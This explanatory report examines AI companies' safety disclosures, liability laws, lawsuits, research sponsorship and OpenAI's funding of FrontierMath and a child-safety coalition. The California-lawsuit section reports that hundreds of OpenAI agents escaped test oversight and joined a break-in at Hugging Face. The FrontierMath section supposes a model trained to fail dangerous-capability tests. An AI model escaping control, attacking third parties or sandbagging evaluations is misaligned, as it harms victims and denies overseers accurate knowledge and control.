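The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a false statement or a misleading omission in the registration document without proving that the company knew about it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed its document in October 2026 and that 93 of the 335 pages were about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned in the document that its models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in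 place.

Length is a poor measure of candour, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and mentions existential risk only briefly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it says little about risks to everyone else. Companies also write these warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A careless company has at least as much reason to include them as a careful one, so the warnings are weak evidence that a company is careful, although they do inform readers about the dangers.

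### Laws that require a safety framework

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with biological weapons.

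The law also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

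The exemption could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI, which had already called the framework's wording ambiguous, said it was confident it had complied. A court might find OpenAI's reading wrong but reasonable, in which case the exemption would protect the company's statements about compliance. It doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework.

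New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version legislators passed in June 2025, developers could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about their safety documents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after securing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California's usually allows 15 days.

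The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.6 million an hour, which would cover SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation in about eight minutes. At that rate, a fine of 3% of annual revenue under the EU AI Act would be about $2 billion.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, testing models itself, ordering a company to reduce a risk, and restricting or withdrawing a model. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter requires a detailed framework and a report on each of the riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the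 safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in another way that they comply.

Even these powers depend on companies reporting incidents. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. The company also has not said whether it told the EU about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may be part of the reason.

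### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in July. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part in the break-in, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law (which covers interference with rights that a community shares), but not SB 53.

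The state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. "Constant oversight" is a statement of fact, so OpenAI would find it harder to defend as an aspiration.

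OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap does not by itself prove deception, since a company can publish a partial list without claiming it is complete. But the public learned the larger figure only because the state investigated. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and heavily edited documents, so the true number may be higher.

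OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The point about other laboratories may support OpenAI's complaint of unfair treatment, but it doesn't answer the charge of deception. It could even help the state's case, because a problem every laboratory has found is easier to foresee.

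California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it repay money and surrender profits. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Together the two would pay at most $400,000 if it counted each of 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. In mid-November the case had not gone beyond the complaint, and the court had not ruled on any of the allegations.

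The same attorney general, Rob Bonta, had secured concessions from OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025, to ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A little over a year later, Bonta accused the company of putting growth and speed before safety. At least eight other states are also suing OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users.

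### The suit based on the companies' own warnings

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The complaint also quotes Musk, Zuckerberg and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

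California alleges that OpenAI's reassurances were false. The nonprofits argue that the companies' warnings are true and that carrying on despite them is unlawful. The two suits are compatible, since a company can warn honestly about AI in general while exaggerating its own precautions.

Unlike the attorney general, private parties such as the nonprofits can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have "lost money or property" because of the conduct they challenge. California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation may qualify if it diverted staff time to counter a threat to its mission, which may help the nonprofits. They would still have to persuade a judge that developing these models is unlawful even though no statute bans it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported on 13 November that no defendant had filed a response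 and no court had ruled.

### Whether liability makes safety claims more credible

The threat of a penalty can make a company's safety promise more credible, because breaking it could cost the company money, but it can also discourage careful companies from promising anything. Suppose, for example, that making a public safety promise brings a company $20 million in extra sales.

| Penalty | Expected cost to a careful company | Expected cost to a careless company | Who makes the promise |
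|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1% chance = $10,000 | 12% chance = $120,000 | Both |
| $1 billion | 1% chance = $10 million | 12% chance = $120 million | Only the careful company |
| $1 billion, with unclear rules | 5% chance = $50 million | 12% chance = $120 million | Neither |

Outsiders can learn something from the promise only in the middle row. That row requires a penalty large enough to deter careless companies and courts accurate enough that careful companies need not fear it. SB 53's penalties look closer to the first row. Heavy penalties for breaking vaguely worded promises could lead to the third.

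The best evidence that law improves what companies say comes from factual disclosures. Anthropic had to disclose its risks to investors, and OpenAI gave an investigator a figure three times as high as the one it had given the public. Laws may also have encouraged regular reporting. GovAI notes that the risk reports in Anthropic's Version 3.0 have roughly the same content as reports already expected in California and under the EU's code. Anthropic might have introduced its reports anyway, so this is weaker evidence than the OpenAI figure.

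The threat of liability adds little deterrence when the harm would be so large that the company could never pay for it. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

### Whether it teaches companies to promise less

The clearest sign that companies promise less under legal pressure is that Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document for California's SB 53. It published this Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect on 1 January. Less than eight weeks later, it announced Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and called the policy a "voluntary framework". If Anthropic had used the old policy as its legal framework, breaking that policy's rule on pausing could have violated state law.

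Despite the separation, the voluntary policy still partly falls under SB 53, because the law's ban on misleading statements covers anything Anthropic says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. The company can drop a promise to pause, but misleading people about its existing safeguards would be illegal.

The timing of the rewrite suggests that liability influenced it, but there is also evidence against this. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which would mean he began months before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. He describes the change mainly as a way to correct design flaws. OpenAI had also loosened its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition explains both changes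 at least as well as fear of lawsuits does.

Karnofsky also considered that the new policy might convince regulators that companies' statements about what would make AI safe were "just cheap talk", or that regulators could not leave safety to the companies. He thought both conclusions were mostly true.

Lawsuits can discourage candour and cooperation as well as promises. If the nonprofits win by quoting executives' warnings, other executives will have a reason to say less about danger. A September suit accuses four companies of unlawfully coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Within about two months, AI companies were facing one suit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another that sought to make them stop. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise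 it to say nothing about slowing down or stopping.

A company that stays silent about safety also takes legal risks. If it knew of a danger and hid it, it could face claims for failing to warn people, and its internal documents might come out in court. SB 53 and the EU's rules also require the largest developers to say something. But California lets each company decide how demanding its framework will be, so a company can comply with a modest one. The EU's code specifies more of what a framework must contain, which makes it harder for signatories to reduce their legal risk by promising less.

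## What a sponsor's money does to credibility

A sponsor's money can change what people think of the sponsor, how much they believe the research it funds, and what that research finds. Each effect can occur without the others. A company could pay for an honest study that nobody believes, or for a slanted one that improves its image. Most of the evidence comes from other industries, especially tobacco, food and medicine, so it is only a rough guide to AI companies.

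### When good works help a company with a bad reputation

Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006), in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations*, ran three experiments on whether charity improves the image of an unpopular company. In the first, 128 students read about an invented Belgian cigarette maker. Some also read that it supported cancer charities, a cause closely tied to the harm cigarettes do, and others read that it supported environmental charities. They learned this either from the company's own advertising or from an independent group that rates companies.

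The second experiment, with 124 students, used the oil company Exxon, which the researchers described as the worst in its industry on the environment. The environment was the related cause, and cancer was the unrelated one. The independent source was a newspaper article. The table gives the students' average ratings on a scale from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

| What the students read | Cigarette maker | Exxon |
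|---|---|---|
| Nothing about charity | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| The company advertised its support for a related cause | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| An independent source reported its support for a related cause | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| The company advertised its support for an unrelated cause | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| An independent source reported its support for an unrelated cause | 4.38 | 5.13 |

The company's charity lowered students' ratings of it when the company advertised its support for a related cause, and raised them only when an independent source reported its support for an unrelated one. The other two combinations made no significant difference. Students in every group assumed the company wanted to improve its image, but they differed over whether it also cared about the cause, and this explained part of the effect on their ratings.

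In the third experiment, the cigarette maker advertised its support for cancer charities, the combination that had backfired before, but this time the students also learned what it had spent. Its rating rose to 4.17 when it gave $18.3 million to the charities and spent $2.1 million advertising the gift, and fell to 1.63 when the sums were reversed. Students liked an invented maker of nicotine patches much more to begin with, and its rating rose from 5.65 to 6.30 in the first case and fell to 4.21 in the second. The students were treating the gift as a costly signal, since a company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to spend almost nine times as much on the charities as on advertising.

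AI safety is a related cause for an AI company. If these results carry over, a company that advertises its sponsorship of a safety conference could look worse to people who already distrust it. Funding cancer research without advertising it might improve the company's image more, though it wouldn't help AI safety.

The results may not carry over to every company. Earlier studies reviewed by Yoon and colleagues found that supporting a related cause helped companies with neutral or good reputations, and in spring 2026 most Americans had no opinion of Anthropic. *CSR as a Selling of Indulgences* predicts that disreputable companies gain more from good works than well-liked ones do, because the good works contrast more with their reputations. The third experiment loosely fits this prediction. Generous giving raised the cigarette maker's rating by 0.90 points and the patch maker's by 0.65, although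 the patch maker had less room to rise.

None of these experiments involved an AI company or a sponsored conference. A logo on a stage is easier to ignore than a paragraph about a donation. Organisers who have taken a sponsor's money are also not an independent source when they thank it.

### How much a conflict of interest costs a paper

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of belief in sponsored work. In autumn 2023, the researchers surveyed leading economists, ordinary academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Each person read short descriptions of nine research findings, seven from economics and two from science, and said how much they believed each one. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest, chosen at random from several, and said how it changed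 their trust.

A conflict of interest cut trust by 28% on average, according to the paper's abstract. In the results section, the drop is 30% for the economics findings alone, with 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones. For the two science findings, trust fell by 42% to 44% in all three groups.

The type of conflict made a large difference, as a selection of the results shows.

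| What people learned about the paper | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| A company supplied the data and could review the paper before its release | −52% |
| The author got $1 million in consulting fees from an interested company | −44% |
| The author of a paper finding chief executives underpaid was seeking a seat on a company's board | −42% |
| The author got $10,000 in consulting fees from an interested company | −37% |
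| The data were private and the finding suited the industry | −27% |
| The data were private and the finding did not suit the industry | −13% |
| The author had testified for the government in a similar case (fee not mentioned) | −8% |
| The data were public | +4% |
| A company supplied the data but gave up its right to review the paper | +12% |

A company's control over the paper mattered more than the size of its payment. Multiplying a consulting fee by 100 lowered trust by only seven more percentage points, whereas a right to review the paper made a difference of 64 points. Barrios and colleagues think people worried more that money would unconsciously shape researchers' judgement than that researchers would sell their results. But each person saw only one fee, so those who saw $10,000 had nothing to compare it with, which may have made the amount seem less important than it is.

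When a company gave up its right of review, trust rose by 23% among ordinary economists and 19% among leading economists, but by only 3% among the public, a rise that could be due to chance. A sponsor that guarantees researchers' independence in a contract may therefore reassure other researchers but not the public.

People also considered whether a finding suited the author or funder. Trust fell by 32% when a Republican donor found that access to abortion had no effect on women's earnings, but did not fall significantly when the donor found a benefit. This is sensible, because a finding that goes against its author's interests is less likely to come from bias. By the same reasoning, a study funded by an AI company deserves more belief if it reports a serious fault in the company's model than if it finds none. More surprisingly, private data lowered trust in a paper by 13% even when the finding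 was bad for the industry. Perhaps people doubted any data that outsiders could not check.

Economists were most forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own field. When an author had received $1 million from a company that used the trading strategy under study, finance specialists cut their trust by 15% and specialists in competition between companies cut theirs by 36%. When a paid witness wrote a paper on supermarket mergers, finance specialists cut their trust by 39% and competition specialists cut theirs by 23%. AI safety researchers may be similarly lenient about money from AI companies.

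All these percentages depend on a conversion that the researchers chose. People picked phrases from a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted "somewhat" as a 20% change and "seriously" as 50%. When they used an AI model to do the conversion, the results were 50% and 75%. The ranking of conflicts is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

### Why hidden conflicts hurt independent researchers

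The 28% figure understates how little people value conflicted work, because readers already suspect that some papers have conflicts before anyone tells them. Barrios and colleagues correct for this with a formula:

discount = r ÷ (1 − λ(1 − r))

Here r is the fall in trust when readers learn of a conflict, and λ is the share of papers they already expect to have one. The researchers set λ to 39%, the share of papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2019 to 2023 with a potential conflict. The discount is then 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.39 × 0.72), which is also about 39%.

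Suppose readers would give 100 points of belief to a paper they knew to be independent and 61 to one they knew to be conflicted. If they cannot tell which kind they are reading, they give it about 85, the average of the two weighted by how common each kind is. If they then learn of a conflict, their belief falls 28%, from 85 to 61. But an independent paper also gets only 85 points, unless readers believe a statement that there was no conflict.

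Only 2% of economists gave an unqualified yes when asked whether economists in general disclose their conflicts adequately, although 78% said yes about themselves. The discount is also sensitive to λ. Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter* reports that 65% of the journal's papers over one year had a conflict under a broader definition. If readers expected that share of papers to have a conflict, the discount would be about 53%.

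### What does not reassure the public

An AI company might hope that a respected partner would make its research more believable. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, using planned studies of trans fats and genetically modified food. In one of their three experiments, 526 people each read about one of the 15 possible combinations of four partners: Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. The researchers chose these four because students in an earlier test viewed them more favourably than similar organisations.

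Most of the distrust came from the company's presence. MSUToday's *Public skeptical of research if tied to a company* (2017) reports that, in one part of the research, 77% of people said something negative about a partnership that included a company, compared with 28% when it did not. Adding the CDC or another partner barely helped. People seem to have thought that a company could bias a study whoever else took part. However, they were judging a planned study, and might have judged a finished one with published data less harshly.

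Open data and outside review do seem to increase trust in research. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans are wary of industry-funded research*, an older survey, found that 58% of Americans said they trusted research less if an industry group had paid for it, while 32% said it made no difference and 10% said they trusted it more. But 57% said they trusted research more when its data were open to the public, and 52% said the same when an independent committee had reviewed it. Distrust of industry funding was highest among people who knew the most about science, at 80%, compared with 30% among those who knew the least, so it is unlikely to be just a misunderstanding of how research works.

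Companies can get around some of this distrust by paying through another organisation. *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* describes a 2020 survey of 1,580 adults, each of whom read a description of one organisation's scientific work. The average trust scores were 4.66 for the cigarette company Philip Morris International, 5.04 for the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and 5.79 for the charity Cancer Research UK. The foundation's description left out that Philip Morris had launched it in 2017 with a pledge of $1 billion. When people learned where the money came from, they had less trust in the foundation's findings and its scientists' honesty, but not in the scientists' competence.

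Suspicion can also spread beyond the researchers who took the money. Kimin Eom, a researcher at the Australian National University, told ANU Reporter (2024) that in an American study, information about scientists' financial motives lowered trust in science itself.

### Whether funding changes the findings

The best evidence that sponsors' money affects research comes from medicine, where most clinical trial reports say who paid and researchers can compare many trials of similar treatments. A 2017 review by Cochrane, which is known for rigorous summaries of medical evidence, covered 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* says its results closely matched those of earlier reviews. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that the previous version of the Cochrane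 review found company-sponsored studies more likely to report that a drug or device worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to recommend the treatment.

Recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. These high rates do not prove bias, since a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail.

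The gap between sponsored and independent results depends on the kind of study. Barrios and colleagues combined 53 articles on sponsorship in medicine. Their figures imply that if half of independent studies had favourable results, so would 56% of sponsored randomised trials, 67% of sponsored studies of whether a drug is worth its cost, and 96% of sponsored observational studies. In observational studies, researchers analyse what happened to people without assigning treatments. Researchers usually have to register a randomised trial's methods in advance, but in an observational study they have more freedom to choose what to count and whom to compare.

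Industry-funded studies do not always find larger benefits than independent ones. In animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, they found smaller benefits, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-funded studies drew conclusions favourable to the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. The difference in conclusions was not quite statistically significant, but it suggests that money can affect how researchers describe a result without inflating the result itself.

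Money can also change a field without changing any individual study. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest researchers whose methods or topics already suit it. Those researchers publish more, win promotion and train students, while others struggle for money. Companies can also pay for sound research on causes of a problem other than their own products, as Coca-Cola did by funding work on obesity and lack of exercise. Checking individual papers for errors would not reveal either effect.

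### Undisclosed ties in social-media research

Social-media companies resemble AI companies more than drug makers do, and some are AI companies themselves. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It used public records to find authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X.

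UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) reports that 49% of the papers studied had industry ties, but only 20% disclosed any. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules required authors to disclose. About a third of the academic editors also had industry ties. The researchers estimate that only a fifth of the papers were free of industry ties among authors, editors and anonymous reviewers.

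Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which directs attention to users, and rare in research on how the platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot say whether the money changed what researchers studied or went to researchers who were already studying those topics. They did not test whether individual findings favoured the companies.

Their definition of a tie is also broad. A paper about Facebook counted if just one co-author had recently written another paper with a Microsoft employee. The 49% is therefore the share of papers with a possible conflict of interest, not the share that were biased. The researchers disclose some links of their own. For example, two belong to a university centre that has received money from Microsoft, and Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences they attended.

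### The dispute over Meta's 2020 election research

Meta worked with outside academics on studies of how its platforms affected the 2020 US election. The academics registered their plans in advance, and the project presented this as assurance that nobody had hidden results. But every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and the two academics who led the project already had ties to the company. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

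The main dispute is over changes Meta made to its platforms during the research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that the company introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced how much of it users saw. The measures did not appear in the published study, so its reviewers could not take them into account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters to factory chimneys only while someone measures the pollution.

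According to Startup Daily, the researchers on one of the studies conceded that other changes to Facebook's algorithm could have led to different results, but stood by their findings. Both positions can be correct, because an experiment can accurately measure Facebook's effect during those months and still be a poor guide to its effect at other times. The academics may have done nothing wrong, but they were studying a product that their partner could alter during the experiment.

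The critics also object to Meta's statistical standards. Meta's researchers had used a lenient test in a paper on whether Facebook improved well-being. The election project used a stricter test, under which a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who left the platform was not significant, though it would have been under the lenient one. The stricter test is good practice when researchers check many outcomes at once, so the lenient test is more open to criticism.

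AI companies could affect outside research in the same way. An outside team that tests a model through a company's website has to trust that the company isn't changing the model or its filters during the test.

### The comparison with Big Tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, argue that technology companies fund universities much as tobacco companies did in the last century. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to cancer, cigarette makers ran advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health first. They also set up a research council, which said in 1986 that it had spent over $130 million on independent research and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. In a 1990 trial, the industry's lawyers showed jurors a list of the universities it had supported.

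Abdalla and Abdalla say the industry used this money to look responsible, influence universities' decisions, steer researchers' questions, and find academics who would speak in its favour. They think technology companies' money can have the same effects, whether or not anyone intends them.

Some of Abdalla and Abdalla's tobacco examples concern events. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a University of Toronto law conference after students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. They also cite research that found symposia on second-hand smoke were more one-sided and lower in quality when they were tobacco-sponsored. These events resemble a sponsored AI safety conference more than drug trials do, though FAccT's rules give its sponsors less control.

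One study examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. Among those who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be traced, 58% had received a grant or award from a large technology company. The share falls to 39% if it includes ethics researchers whose funding could not be traced. Among all AI researchers with traceable funding, the share was also 58%, so these figures give no sign that companies were singling out people who worked on ethics.

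Abdalla and Abdalla concede several weaknesses in their comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the harm from an algorithm is harder to identify than a death from smoking. Lawsuits eventually uncovered internal documents that revealed the tobacco companies' motives, but Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable evidence about technology companies. Academics also often need a company's permission to study its systems. Researchers could establish the dangers of smoking without a cigarette maker's data, but they can learn only a limited amount about a closed AI model without its developer's help. Refusing all contact with AI companies would therefore hinder research more than refusing contact with tobacco companies would.

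Another problem is that Abdalla and Abdalla chose tobacco partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction", which they hoped would make academics examine their own funding more critically. That may work, but disgust at cigarette companies is no guide to how much bias to expect from an AI company's grant. The comparison is more useful for showing what to look for, such as lawyers choosing which projects to fund, than as evidence that these things are happening.

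### Whether the public's discount is about right

An invented example shows how far readers should discount sponsored medical research. Suppose researchers test 100 treatments, of which 60 work. Independent studies produce favourable results for 48 of the treatments that work and 2 of the 40 that don't. Now suppose sponsorship turns enough of the 50 unfavourable results, chosen at random, into favourable ones to produce the gaps that Barrios and colleagues found.

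| | Independent studies | Sponsored randomised trials | Sponsored observational studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results | 50 | 56 | 96 |
| Treatments among them that work | 48 | about 49 | about 59 |
| Chance that a favourable result is right | 96% | 88% | 62% |
| Justified discount | – | 8% | 36% |

The survey's average discount of 39% would be far too large for a randomised trial and about right for an observational study. This example treats the whole gap as bias. If companies also tend to test better drugs, the justified discounts are smaller.

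Barrios and colleagues ran a similar check on papers about quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. All the papers with central-bank authors found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the others. The researchers calculated that a rational reader who learned of a central-bank tie should cut trust by 16%. They compared this with the survey, where trust fell by 14.5% for authors who had testified for the government.

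That match is weaker than it looks. The 14.5% is the average of two results, 8% when the survey did not mention the author's fee and 21% when it did. The calculation also assumes a bias too weak to fit the evidence, since it would make only about 71% of central-bank papers report an effect. A bias strong enough to make all of them report one would justify a cut of about 26%, so people may have been too trusting in this case.

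Conflicts of interest may also reduce people's trust much less in practice than in a survey where they have just been told about one. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between conflicted and unconflicted papers in two economics journals. They also describe a study in which disclosing industry ties made a paper only 7% to 16.5% less likely to appear on a list of recommended research for family doctors.

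A similar calculation for AI safety would require knowing how often funded and independent researchers reach favourable verdicts on the same systems. Until someone measures that, the observational figure is probably the better guide, because journals that publish technology research do not usually require researchers to register their studies in advance.

Company funding should reduce some studies' credibility more than others'. A study should lose little credibility if its authors could publish whatever they found and its data are open, and a lot if the company could have blocked it. In an article about their survey, Barrios and colleagues propose that journals publish researchers' agreements with data providers and reject papers that a provider had the right to block for any reason other than protecting confidential information. They do not argue for banning company funding, because they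 did not measure its benefits.

Readers can trust a paper less because of its sponsor only if they know about the money. Most readers would not have done so for the 29% of social-media papers whose industry ties were not visible.

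## Hidden funding and evaluators paid by the industry

OpenAI has paid for at least two projects, a mathematics test for AI models and a child safety campaign. Some of the people who worked on or endorsed them did not know of its role. Both projects relied on outsiders' names or expertise for credibility. Organisations that test AI models for danger tend to disclose more about their funding, but they still need AI companies to give them access, and some critics think their donors are too close to the industry.

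### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Researchers use such sets, called benchmarks, to compare AI models. Epoch kept the problems private because a model that had seen the answers in training could score well without being good at mathematics.

OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the company could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or solutions with anyone else.

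Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch then announced the partnership and credited OpenAI in its paper, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them. The public learned that OpenAI had supported the test at about the time OpenAI announced a high score on it.

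Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying. Epoch concedes that its contract allowed it to tell them this much, and its staff said they had told some contributors but not others. Epoch says its communication "should have been more systematic and transparent". It says it approached several possible funders because good problems are expensive to produce on this scale. It promised to tell future contributors, before they take part, about industry funding and access to the data, and to publish the same information for each benchmark.

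### Why access to the answers mattered

OpenAI's access to the problems was a bigger concern than its funding, since the answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong whoever pays for the question. OpenAI could test experimental models on problems its rivals had never seen, and use the scores to decide which designs to pursue. Epoch's staff said OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Using the scores to choose between designs would not break that promise. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it without an independent test.

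The 50 problems with withheld solutions allow such a test, but only a rough one. Suppose a model solves 25% of the other 250 problems, and the 50 are equally hard. Without an unfair advantage, it should solve 12 or 13 of the 50, but chance could easily produce any number from 7 to 18. The model would have to do about 12 percentage points worse on the 50 before anyone could be fairly sure that access had helped it, so a smaller advantage would probably go unnoticed.

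FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, but safety frameworks rely on similar tests. A company that owned a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have an incentive to score low rather than high, because a low score would spare it from adding safeguards. It could train the model to fail those questions while leaving the dangerous knowledge in place.

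### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The second case began with a California bill, AB 1064. According to the California Assembly, it would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology firms opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

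Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed rival ballot measures on rules for chatbots. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) named itself as the act's author. The measure would have required companies to identify young users, protect them from emotional manipulation and undergo independent safety audits each year. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. Building trust, he said, was "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate".

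OpenAI publicly supported the measure, but its role became harder to see when a new body, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, began recruiting other groups. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, investigated. The table combines public documents with the Standard's findings, as Zukas (2026) relayed them in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition*, a post on the blog of a company that sells privacy software.

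| Date in 2026 | Document | Mention of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Joint announcement of the ballot measure | Named as a backer |
| 22 January | State filing signed by an OpenAI executive | Coalition listed as "sponsored by OpenAI" |
| February | Emails to child-safety groups | Only in small print on an attached flyer; the emails called the initiative "sponsored by Common Sense" |
| March | Emails asking groups to endorse principles on child safety | None, even in small print |
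| 17 March | Coalition's public launch | None on the website's home page or membership page |
| 1 April | The Standard's report | Named as the coalition's only funder |

Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* adds that OpenAI had reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the act, and that the company did not answer a request for comment. It also notes that Altman heads another company that sells age-verification services, which the act could have made more valuable. Groups might have wanted to know that before agreeing to be named as supporters.

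The coalition listed 14 member organisations at its launch. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's involvement, and a third said it first heard of the connection from the Standard. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but did not accuse OpenAI of lying. Josh Golin, who runs the children's group Fairplay, had declined to join after discovering the connection, according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*.

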